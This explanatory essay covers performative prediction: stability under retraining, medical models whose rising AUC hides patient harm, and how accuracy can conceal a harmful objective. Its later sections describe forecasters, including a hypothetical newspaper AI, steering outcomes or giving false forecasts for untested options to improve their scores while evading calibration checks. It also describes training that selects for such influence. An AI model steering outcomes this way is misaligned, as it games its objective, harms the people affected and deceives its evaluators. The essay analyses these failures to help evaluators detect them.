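Stability would be stronger evidence if it were hard to achieve. It seemed hard until recently, because the known guarantees applied only when a model's influence on the data was weak and smooth. Outside those conditions, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard even when one exists, which means computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to work in general.

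*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids the difficulty by allowing mixtures. The organisation keeps the models it has deployed and picks one at random for each prediction. If Regret_T is a learner's total excess loss over T rounds, compared with the best single model in hindsight, then a mixture that gives equal weight to all T models has an average loss within

Regret_T / T

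of the best that any single model could achieve on the same data. For a no-regret method, this gap shrinks to zero and the mixture becomes stable, however people respond to predictions.

Suppose the lender refits its model to all past data after each applicant. If the loss is strongly convex with parameter γ and its slope never exceeds G, the gap after T applicants is at most G²/(2γ) × (log T + 1)/T on average. Here G and γ are both 2, so the gap is at most 0.008 after 1,000 applicants. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps and is the basis of most modern machine learning, is also a suitable method. Its gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for any convex loss. The result extends to several organisations whose models affect one another's data, provided each uses a suitable method.

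Reaching stability needn't take many deployments either. Farina and Perdomo give a procedure that finds a stable mixture of models for any distribution map. The number of deployments it needs is roughly proportional to the number of model parameters and grows only logarithmically with the precision required. If the earlier conditions of weak and smooth influence hold, the organisation can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model.

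The rates for refitting and gradient descent assume a convex loss, which deep neural networks generally don't have. An organisation that deploys only its newest model may keep changing it without settling, even when the mixture of all its past models is stable. But the convex case includes the simple scoring models that many lenders and public agencies use, and an evaluator who pools the records of several releases gets the mixture that the theorem describes.

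Stability does little to distinguish good models from bad ones, because ordinary training tends to produce it whether a model's influence on outcomes is negligible, helpful or severely harmful.

On the road that jams when the forecast is below one half, a service that refits to every day so far might forecast 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, and so on, approaching 50%. The loss approaches 0.25, and no single forecast can do better, because drivers always do the opposite of what the service predicts. In Perdomo's example, the forecasts are also near 50%, the outcome happens about half the time, and the loss is about 0.25, but a loss of 0.01 is possible. Both systems are stable, and telling that the first is at the best possible loss and the second is close to the worst requires knowing how people respond to other forecasts. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* lists as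 an open question which conditions on the distribution map would make stable points optimal.

### The case for stability

There are still good reasons to want a stable model. One, which Perdomo and colleagues stress, is that its predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them, while an ordinary model may match only past outcomes. In the lending example, a regulator can read the stable model's forecast of 75% as the default rate that the lender's current interest rates will produce. The performatively optimal model has a lower average loss, but its forecast of 83.3% would mislead anyone who took it literally. This argument is weaker when the model is too simple for the data, like the lender's software that gives everyone the same forecast.

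Stability is also much easier to verify. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it as a property of a single model, whereas confirming optimality means checking every possible model on the data it would produce. They note that a lender may need years to see who defaults. A lender looking for the optimum by testing models on real borrowers would have to wait that long for each one, while charging people interest rates set partly as an experiment.

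The third argument concerns intent. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender that minimises performative risk directly trades learning off against steering. Retraining takes the latest data as given, so it doesn't reward the lender for changing who defaults. A lender that moved from the stable model to the optimum would raise the risky group's default rate by 1.7 points to get a slightly lower average loss. Requiring lenders to keep to stable models would rule that out.

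This is a reasonable case for seeking stability rather than performative optimality, at least when the loss measures only forecast error. A stable model can still do harm, since a lender can raise default rates without trying to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that their check for stability is "not to say that there is no model of smaller loss", and a smaller loss is itself a modest standard when it reflects only forecast error.

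A failed check can be more informative to an evaluator than a passed one. Retraining removes four fifths of the lender's forecast error at each release, so an ordinary mistake should soon disappear. The performatively optimal model, by contrast, would overstate the risky group's default rate by nearly seven points every year, and refitting it to its own data would reduce θ from 0.333 to 0.267. If a lender's forecasts miss in the same direction release after release, the lender either isn't updating its model or has some reason to keep the forecasts extreme. The evaluator can start to distinguish these explanations by asking for the refits that the lender ran but didn't deploy.

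## Accurate predictions that leave people worse off

The lender can also point to its model's AUC, which measures how well the model ranks people. If the two groups are the same size, the stable model has an AUC of 0.70 on the records from before the launch, when 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group defaulted. On today's records, where the default rates are 75% and 25%, its AUC is 0.75. The AUC has risen because the lender's interest rates have pushed the two groups' default rates further apart.

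Doctors also act on forecasts, sometimes in decisions that affect whether patients live. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues worked out when a model can harm patients while its AUC holds steady or rises.

### Treating the wrong patients

Their main example is a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, specialists advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre decides to keep radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, and its researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model predicts lower survival for them and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours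 respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients it helped and kept it for patients who get only the side effects.

As an illustration, suppose the two groups are the same size. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of patients with fast ones survive for six months. Without it, survival stays at 60% in the slow group but falls to 30% in the fast group.

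| | Everyone treated (before the model) | Only slow tumours treated (the model's policy) | Only fast tumours treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow tumours | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast tumours | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Overall survival | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Model's AUC | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

When a model gives only two different forecasts, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of the dead who had the lower one. Before the change, 55 of every 100 patients survived, 30 of them with slow tumours, and 45 died, 25 of them with fast tumours. The AUC was (30/55 + 25/45)/2, or 0.55. Afterwards, 45 survive, 30 of them with slow tumours, and 55 die, 35 of them with fast tumours, which gives (30/45 + 35/55)/2, or 0.65. All ten extra deaths are among patients the model ranked lower, which raises its AUC.

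The last column shows a policy that would have met the centre's aim. Treating only fast tumours halves the number of people who get radiotherapy without increasing deaths, but it leaves the AUC at 0.55. A manager who used AUC to choose between the two ways of cutting treatment would pick the one with ten more deaths per hundred patients.

The centre had treated everyone, so its records lacked overlap and it couldn't have found the better policy in them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, or the effect of treatment on that outcome. Building these models requires large randomised trials that recorded patients' characteristics, or observational data that include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

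### When harm goes with a steady or rising AUC

The formal results cover a setting where patients differ in one binary feature X, and both the treatment and the outcome Y are binary. Before the model was deployed, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Now they treat patients whose predicted probability of Y = 1 is above a threshold, so one group defined by X is treated and the other is not. The mix of patients stays the same.

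A model is harmful for a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This differs from the usual meaning, and it can apply to a model that improves outcomes.

Since the old policy treated everyone alike and the new one separates the groups, the treatment changes for exactly one group. The other group's outcomes stay the same, so a model that harms one group also makes the average outcome worse. Two propositions then describe when AUC holds up and when patients suffer:

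- **AUC.** If treatment makes Y = 1 more likely in both groups, or at least never less likely, the AUC can't fall. If treatment makes Y = 1 less likely in both groups, the AUC must fall.
- **Harm.** When Y = 1 is the good outcome, the model harms a group exactly when the new policy withdraws a treatment that helped the group or introduces one that hurts it. When Y = 1 is the bad outcome, the same holds with the inequalities reversed.

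The first proposition holds because doctors treat the group with the higher forecast. If everyone was treated before deployment, the group with the lower forecast loses the treatment and Y = 1 becomes rarer there. If no one was treated before, the group with the higher forecast gains the treatment and Y = 1 becomes more common there. Either change widens the gap between the groups in the direction the model predicted.

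Neither proposition depends on how accurate the model was on historical data. A hospital that validates a model thoroughly, including on patients from elsewhere, still doesn't know whether acting on its predictions will help.

Harm therefore coincides with a rising AUC when doctors who used to give everyone a helpful treatment start reserving it for patients with good prospects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. They don't show that the score does harm, which depends on whether treatment is futile for those patients.

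Because only one group's treatment changes, an evaluator who knows the earlier policy can tell whether that group got better or worse from whether AUC rose or fell.

| Who gets treated under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
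| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | No one treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. The patients with a good outlook were treated before deployment and still are, so AUC can only rise if the others do worse.

To see whether such cases need unusual conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of group size, baseline risk and treatment effect, and kept those in which the treatment helped on average, as an approved treatment should. They found harmful models whose AUC rose even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. They also found such models when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case the first proposition doesn't cover. In some runs the AUC rose by more than 0.1, which a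 hospital would normally consider a large improvement.

The table is less useful outside this setting. The lender's model changes the interest rate for both groups at once. Its AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.75 while the risky group does worse, the safe group does better and the overall default rate stays at 50%, so no single entry in the table fits. The method also needs the AUC from before deployment, and an evaluator may no longer have those records. van Amsterdam and colleagues leave continuous features and more varied earlier policies to future work. They recommend the table only for judging models already in use that were deployed without a proper evaluation.

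### Calibration before and after

Calibration behaves differently from AUC. In the radiotherapy example, the original model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive after the policy change. Comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal this 20-point gap.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that a model is calibrated on historical data and leads doctors to treat one group but not the other. It stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, in each group, either the treatment policy stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on the average outcome. The argument is short. The forecast for a group matched its outcomes before deployment and matches them now, and the forecast hasn't changed, so the outcomes haven't either. If the group's treatment did change, the treatment must make no difference to its average.

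They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This is a little too strong, because it counts only the outcome that the model predicts. If only fast tumours are treated, survival stays at 60% and 50%, so the old forecasts remain correct, but half of the patients avoid the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. A change with an average effect of zero can also help some patients and harm others.

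The theorem also assumes that nothing else alters survival. Better general care could offset the deaths and make the old forecast look right, as the stronger economy did for the lender.

### How retraining hides the harm

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a single deployment with no update. What an update does is a derivation from their setting and the illustrative numbers, and isn't a result in their paper.

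The centre notices that its forecast for fast tumours is 20 points too high and refits the model to the latest records, which lowers the forecast to 30%. The forecast for slow tumours is still 60%, so if the treatment threshold is 55%, doctors continue to treat the same groups as before. The next year, the survival rate for fast tumours is again 30%, and the model is calibrated.

| Stage | Forecast survival, fast tumours | Actual survival, fast tumours | Squared loss | AUC | Overall survival |
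|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy change | 50% | 50% | 0.245 | 0.55 | 55% |
| Original model in use | 50% | 30% | 0.245 | 0.65 | 45% |
| Refitted model in use | 30% | 30% | 0.225 | 0.65 | 45% |

Of these accuracy measures, only the calibration gap got worse when more patients began to die. The squared loss didn't change, because a 50% forecast gives a loss of 0.25 for that group whatever happens. Refitting closes the gap and lowers the squared loss. The centre has now reached a stable point, with a model that is perfectly calibrated and has better discrimination and a lower loss than at launch, but ten more patients per hundred die than before it had a model.

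The theorem still holds for the refitted model, which is calibrated on both its training data and the data that follow its deployment. Replacing the previous version with it changed nothing, and all of the harm had already happened when the first version went into use.

Refitting also makes the policy less likely to be reversed by accident. Suppose the centre later gets more money for radiotherapy and lowers its threshold to 45%. Patients with fast tumours would have qualified for treatment again under the original forecast of 50%, but they still don't qualify under the refitted forecast of 30%.

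*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same sequence for ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of a patient's lungs. In this illustration, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so it refuses him and others like him, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on records from 2020 to 2025, it predicts a 0% chance for such patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't tell whether it would now help these patients because it hasn't treated any of them.

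### Warnings that look worse because they work

A fall in a model's measured performance can be a good sign. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a 40% risk of a dangerous complication, the other half have a 10% risk, and doctors have not yet given anyone preventive treatment. A model identifies the high-risk half, doctors treat them, and their risk drops to 20%. Complications fall from 25 to 15 per hundred patients. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer, and its 40% forecast appears to be twice the true risk. This case belongs in the bottom row of the earlier table, where a falling AUC means benefit.

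A hospital that withdrew the model for poor performance would bring back ten complications per hundred patients. The model's AUC on new records would then return to 0.70, and the staff might conclude that they had misjudged the model. If they kept the model and refitted it instead, the update would be biased in the way described earlier for risk scores.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* suggests recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they usually follow them and the predicted events don't occur, the apparent loss of accuracy may be a reason to use the model more widely. If they mostly ignore the warnings, the model can't have prevented the events, and its predictions were probably wrong. Adherence can't show whether the model is helping when a treatment does harm, as in the radiotherapy example, where doctors follow the model every time.

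### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

The best-studied real case is in intensive care. Many people whose hearts have been restarted remain in a coma, and most of those who die do so after doctors and relatives decide to withdraw life support because recovery seems unlikely. Doctors usually make these forecasts by combining several tests, rarely with a trained model, but the forecasts are performative in the same way. A patient with a poor prognosis who is taken off a ventilator dies, and the prognosis is recorded as correct. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that nobody can learn from such a prognosis when it is wrong, because the death conceals the mistake.

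*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from forecasts that change only how it comes about. For example, two patients may both die after doctors withdraw treatment, but one would have died anyway and the other would have recovered. An evaluator needs to know how many patients there are of each kind.

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, estimated this by comparing countries. They took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support on neurological grounds more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest, the earliest time at which European guidelines recommend a prognosis. They matched them with patients in South Korean and Italian hospitals that rarely or never withdraw life support, using age, the circumstances of the arrest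 and the number of guideline-listed signs of a poor outcome, such as certain brain-wave patterns.

The pessimism was justified for the 303 of 497 patients who had at least two warning signs. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more signs was living independently six months later, so the true rate of independent living at that point is probably below 1%. Between 15% and 25% of the matched patients were alive but severely disabled.

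The results were very different when the researchers matched patients regardless of the number of signs. Only one of the 298 withdrawn patients with a Korean match recovered well, and none of the 166 with an Italian match did, while 18% of the matched Korean patients and 26% of the matched Italian patients recovered well. After adjusting for differences in risk, Lagebrant and colleagues estimated that 17% to 18% of all the withdrawn patients would have recovered well with continued treatment. Their abstract applies the 18% to patients with an uncertain prognosis, but the calculation covers everyone whose treatment stopped. Since nobody with two or more signs was expected to recover, the missed recoveries would all be among the remaining 194 or so patients, and would make up over 40% of them. The 40% is rough because it combines two separate analyses.

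If the estimate is right, the records overstate the accuracy of the prognoses. Only one of the 497 patients did well, so a poor prognosis looks correct 99.8% of the time. It would have been correct about 82% of the time if treatment had continued.

The 18% estimate may be too high. Doctors may have seen signs of severe injury that the databases didn't record, in which case the patients whose treatment was withdrawn were sicker than their matches. The withdrawn patients also came from two randomised trials, while their matches came from two observational studies. And if 88 of the 2,768 eligible trial patients had missed a recovery, the trials' overall rate of good outcomes should have been about three points lower. When Lagebrant and colleagues matched all eligible patients, whether or not doctors had withdrawn treatment, the rate was 31% to 32% in both groups. Better care in the trial hospitals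 could have offset the loss, but the result doesn't support a large effect.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts instead. They used the records of 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American centre from 2010 to 2022. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest, where limits on treatment may also have contributed. Groups drawn from 38 specialists reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

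| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it this high | All the experts on the case thought it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of deaths | 15.9% of deaths |
| 5% or more | 31.0% of deaths | 4.9% of deaths |
| 10% or more | 14.2% of deaths | 1.3% of deaths |

These percentages count patients who had some chance of recovery, so they are much larger than the share who would have recovered. The typical estimate of a patient's chances was below 1%. The experts may have been too pessimistic, because they knew that the patients had died and most had trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common. No outcomes exist to check their estimates against. But when the researchers slipped in 30 patients who had survived, the experts did recognise them as recoverable, typically rating their chances above 50%.

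Without such judgements, the records show only that between 26% and 86% of the patients at this centre could have done well. The lower figure applies if every uncertain death would have happened anyway, and the higher figure if none would have. Elmer and colleagues consider this range too wide to be useful.

A smaller German study suggests that doctors seldom withdraw treatment from patients who would recover. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well. None of the 16 patients with two or more unfavourable test results in the first 14 days had recovered well, but with so few patients, the true rate of good recovery in this group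 could be as high as about 17%.

Goetze and colleagues then examined 39 patients left out of the main analysis because their treatment had stopped early. On admission these patients looked like the others, but within two weeks their test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who went on to do poorly. A statistical model fitted to patients whose treatment continued predicted at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data. The researchers accept that this makes a self-fulfilling bias less likely but does not rule it out.

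Timing also matters. One of their 15 patients with two unfavourable results in the first week recovered, and that patient's results had returned to normal by the second week. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* (2026) reported that 9.4% of patients in its cohort who were still comatose at 72 hours eventually woke. Sedatives that were slow to wear off probably delayed some of these awakenings.

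The evidence is therefore strong that a forecast based on two or more agreeing signs is sound, but much weaker on what happens to patients with fewer signs. Some of them would probably recover with continued treatment, but estimates of how many depend heavily on the method. Even hospitals that never withdraw life support aren't a perfect baseline, because doctors there may treat patients less intensively when they expect them to do badly, as Elmer and colleagues note.

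### What regulators monitor and what a trial would add

van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed what medical regulators asked for as of April 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration had published principles for machine learning in medical devices that call for monitoring after deployment. They also let a manufacturer describe planned updates when it first applies for approval, so that it needn't seek approval again for each one. The European Medicines Agency had recommended planned monitoring in a paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines. In both cases the monitoring was mostly or entirely of predictive performance. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how acting on predictions might affect later performance, according to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*.

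Such rules would work badly for the radiotherapy centre. AUC monitoring would show an improvement, and although calibration monitoring would raise an alarm, an approved plan to refit the model whenever its calibration slips would remove the alarm and leave the policy in place. Whenever it refits the model, the centre should at least have to report how many patients in each group get the treatment and how many survive. A fall in radiotherapy for fast tumours from 100% to zero, along with a fall in survival from 50% to 30%, would be hard to overlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour this kind of monitoring in some cases, but warn that it has the usual weaknesses of before-and-after comparisons.

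Their preferred test is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model and compares the average outcomes of their patients. Randomising caregivers instead of patients prevents a doctor from seeing forecasts for some patients and applying what she learns to the others. In the radiotherapy example, survival would be 45% with the model and 55% without it. If patients' outcomes were independent, that difference would be twice its standard error with about 200 patients in each group. The trial would need more than that, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

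The trial would produce the same result after the centre had refitted its model, as long as doctors without access went back to treating everyone. The comparison doesn't use the model's calibration or AUC. But if doctors had come to regard radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours as pointless, those without the model might withhold it too, and the trial would show no difference. The trial is best run before the model has changed what doctors consider normal care.

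Trials of this kind are expensive and can take years, and by the end the model or the patient population may have changed. Some would also be unethical. Few doctors would let chance decide whether to continue life support, which is why Lagebrant and colleagues relied on matching. Where a cluster trial isn't feasible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies as the next best option.

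## When a stable point hides a harmful objective

The radiotherapy centre wanted to spare patients a useless treatment, and its refitted model did well on every accuracy measure while more of those patients died. A hospital that only wanted to spend less on them could have produced the same figures. So an evaluator who knows what they can infer from accuracy about outcomes still has to ask what they can infer about the objective, which is whatever the model, or the organisation that tunes it, actually selects for.

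### Two forecasts that both come true

In a hypothetical example, a second lender's applicants all look alike on paper, so it makes one default forecast for all of them. Before it had a model, 30% of them defaulted. Now it charges a high interest rate if the forecast is above 50% and a low rate otherwise. At the high rate 90% of borrowers default, and at the low rate 20% do.

If the forecast is 20%, borrowers get the low rate and 20% of them default, while if it is 90%, they get the high rate and 90% default. Both forecasts are calibrated, and refitting to the data that either one produces gives the same forecast again.

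| | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | Low | High |
| Actual default rate | 20% | 90% |
| Squared loss | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Loss of the other forecast on the same records | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Default compared with 30% before the model | 10 points lower | 60 points higher |

The harmful forecast has the lower loss because squared loss also penalises uncertainty, and a 90% default rate is closer to certainty than a 20% one. No other forecast has a lower loss once the lender acts on it, so 90% is the performative optimum as well as a stable point. An evaluator who tested the 20% forecast on the current records would find a loss of 0.58 and reject it, although using it would prevent 70 defaults for every 100 borrowers.

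A lender that wanted only accurate forecasts, and knew how its forecasts affect borrowers, would choose to forecast a 90% default rate. So would a lender that profits from defaults, perhaps because late fees and seized collateral bring in more than repayments do. A lender that wanted its borrowers to repay would choose a 20% forecast and accept a prediction error nearly twice as high.

A lender that simply refits to its latest data would end at 20% too. The pre-launch records give a first forecast of 30%, which leads to the low rate, and the next refit gives 20%. But the end point depends on the first forecast. In a town where a factory closure had already pushed default up to 55%, the same procedure would forecast 55%, trigger the high rate and settle at 90%.

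### What accuracy shows about the aim

To judge the lender's aim, the evaluator has to compare explanations of the same records. Bayes' rule gives the comparison as a product:

odds of a benign aim after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | benign aim) / P(record | harmful aim).

Accuracy therefore supports a benign aim only as far as it is likelier under a benign aim than under a harmful one.

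Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the lender is four times as likely to mean well as to profit from default. The lender then shows that its forecasts match outcomes and that refitting the model leaves it unchanged. Both kinds of lender are equally likely to be able to show this, so the likelihood ratio is one and the odds stay at four to one.

The low loss is evidence against the lender's good intentions. Suppose the initial probability that the lender means well is 80%, or odds of four to one. Suppose also that a well-meaning lender would end up with a 90% default rate and a loss of 0.09 in one case out of ten, because its borrowers really are that risky or because its model started badly, while a lender that profits from default would do so in nine cases out of ten. The likelihood ratio is then one to nine, so the odds fall to four to nine and the probability that the lender means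 well falls to 31%.

If the two stable forecasts were instead 10% and 80%, the one that is better for borrowers would have a loss of 0.09 and the harmful one 0.16, so a lender that cared only about accuracy would choose the first. To know which case applies, the evaluator needs to know about both stable points, but the records come from only one.

A pre-deployment baseline would also help here. An evaluator who knew that the default rate was 30% before launch, and that the lender claimed only to have refitted its model, could ask how refitting alone had led to 90%.

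Borrowers have no reason to care whether their lender seeks accuracy or profit, since they pay the same high rate either way. The difference matters to a regulator because changing the loss function would alter the behaviour of the lender that seeks accuracy, but the one that seeks profit would find another way to justify the same rate.

### When calibration gives steering away

The evaluator can detect steering more easily in the main lending example. The performative optimum forecasts that 83.3% of the risky group will default, but 76.7% do, a gap of about five standard errors with 1,000 risky applicants. A lender using the stable model would pass a calibration check about 95% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a lender using the performative optimum. Passing the check is therefore strong evidence against this kind of steering.

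The two lenders differ in how borrowers respond to a small change in the forecast. With R(p) again standing for the default rate that follows a forecast p, the expected squared loss is

R(p)(1 − R(p)) + (R(p) − p)².

At a stable forecast the squared gap is at its minimum of zero, so a tiny change in p affects only the other term of the loss. The loss then changes at the rate R′(p)(1 − 2p), where R′ is the slope of the response. For the main lender the slope is 0.2 and p is 0.75, which gives −0.1. Raising the forecast by one point lowers the loss by about 0.001, which is why the performative optimum is an exaggerated forecast. For the second lender the slope at 90% is zero, because forecasts of 85% and 95% lead to the same high rate. Exaggerating there does not lower the loss, so a lender that steers stays perfectly calibrated.

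*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest forecast alone has the best expected score whenever forecasts don't affect outcomes. Squared loss and the logarithmic loss that developers use to train language models are both strictly proper. The paper shows that if outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts, and the slope of that response doesn't happen to be zero at a forecast that comes true, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability that results from making it, unless it assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

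This is useful to an evaluator because steering to improve the score usually leaves a calibration gap. For squared loss and a yes-or-no outcome, their bound on the gap is the steepest slope of the response multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the main lending example, the bound is 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 points, which equals the actual gap.

Many gaps would be harder to see. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly drawn responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, but in a quarter of cases it was below 0.042. An evaluator with a few hundred records could easily miss a gap that small.

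Their example of a bank run shows how a forecaster that tries only to improve its score might behave. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run, and readers react. If it forecasts 10%, 60% or 90%, a run happens with that probability. Retraining from any starting forecast below 60% ends at 10%, and from any above 60% it ends at 90%. The squared loss is 0.09 at both ends, so an honest forecaster scores the same whether it ends in calm or panic. If the forecast doesn't have to be honest, the example's formula gives the lowest loss, 0.054, to an announcement that a run is certain. A run then happens 94.6% of the time. The best forecast below 60% has a loss of about 0.078. On average, an evaluator would have to wait through about 18 announcements of a certain run before seeing a bank survive one.

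### Forecasts that nobody can check

A forecaster can also steer decisions by giving a false forecast for an option that nobody then takes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example of this from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. In a medical version, half of patients recover under treatment A and a quarter under treatment B. A model forecasts the recovery rate under each, and doctors choose whichever treatment has the higher forecast.

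With honest forecasts the doctors choose A, and the squared loss is 0.25. If the model instead forecasts a 20% chance of recovery for A and 25% for B, the doctors choose B, a quarter of patients recover, and the loss falls to 0.19. The forecast for B is exactly right, and the false forecast for A is never tested because no patient receives A. Half as many patients recover as with honest forecasts, but no accuracy measure computed from the hospital's records would reveal the problem.

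If a few doctors ignored the model and gave treatment A anyway, about half of their patients would recover, compared with the forecast 20%, which would reveal the model's error. These cases would be the only evidence about treatment A once the model had ruled it out, though hospitals often treat such departures from a model's advice as a compliance problem.

### What conceals an aim and what exposes it

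Whether an evaluator can read an aim from a record depends on a handful of features of the case.

| Feature | Conceals the aim when | Exposes it when |
|---|---|---|
| Stable points | Several exist and all the records come from one | Another branch or period has settled at a different one |
| Response to small changes in the forecast | It is flat, as it is away from a cut-off | It slopes, so steering leaves a calibration gap |
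| Route of the harm | It runs through the outcomes that the model predicts | It appears elsewhere, such as in fees or in who gets treated |
| Loss function | It counts only forecast error | It also counts outcomes, measured against a stated baseline |
| Variation | Everybody gets the same decision | Similar people get different decisions for unrelated reasons |

The second lender's forecast of 90% meets every condition for concealment, and a test that works well on the main lender fails to detect its effect. Suppose an evaluator persuades the second lender to toss a coin for each applicant and forecast either 85% or 95%. Both groups pay the high rate, 90% of each group default, and the estimated effect of the forecast is zero. The evaluator would report that the model has no influence on borrowers, although it has tripled their default rate.

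The noise added to the forecast has to be large enough to change the lender's decision. If the lender instead gave the low rate to ten applicants chosen at random and the high rate to another ten, about two of the first ten and nine of the other ten would default. Those twenty loans would show that the high rate causes defaults, which years of accurate forecasts had not shown. An evaluator should therefore find out how the lender uses a forecast before choosing how much to vary it.

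The check on the main lender works only if the evaluator tests the number that sets the interest rate. Otherwise, a lender could set rates using an exaggerated score and show the evaluator a separate, well-calibrated forecast of the resulting defaults. Comparing each borrower's rate with the forecast on file would reveal the mismatch.

### Training that selects for influence

An organisation can get steering without wanting it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked which training procedures would produce a model that lowers its loss by changing its own data. They built tests simple enough that any failure would be easy to see.

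In one test, a model makes two numerical forecasts at each step. Both targets average zero, so the best forecasts are zero. But if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for one target, the other target stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The model can thus accept a worse score now for a better one later. Models trained with ordinary gradient training almost never did this. The researchers then kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to forecast more than 0.5 for that target.

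In another test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to give up some immediate reward to cooperate with its own next move. The researchers trained it to value only immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again produced cooperation. So did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, in three of five runs, even though it involved no selection among copies. The agent's choice tended to match its previous one, so cooperating appeared to increase its reward.

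Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users, by design, grow more interested in the topics they see and drift away if the topics don't suit them. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, and it changed users' interests and the mix of users more. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change even at the same accuracy. These were toy environments, so they show that a change of training procedure can be enough to produce steering, but not how often it does so in commercial systems.

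Many organisations do something like population-based training by hand when they run several versions of a model and keep those with the lowest error after deployment. Suppose the second lender has 20 branches, each refitting a forecast to its own records. In 17 towns the default rate before the model was below 50%, and those branches settle at a forecast of 20%. In three poorer towns it was above 50%, and those branches settle at 90%. Head office reviews forecast error, finds a loss of 0.16 in the 17 branches and 0.09 in the three, and installs the three branches' model everywhere. Nobody in the company wanted more defaults, but the default rate in the other 17 towns rises from 20% to 90%. The model's error falls in all 17, so the review looks like a success.

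*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways that steering could arise without anyone training for it directly. One is this kind of selection, whether by population-based training or by economic competition. A model might also search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, or learn to forecast well on historical data and then generalise badly once its forecasts can affect events. Finally, developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient updates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the concern that an advanced AI system that maximised its long-term accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable. Even a system that tried only to be correct might have several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from, as the second lender does.

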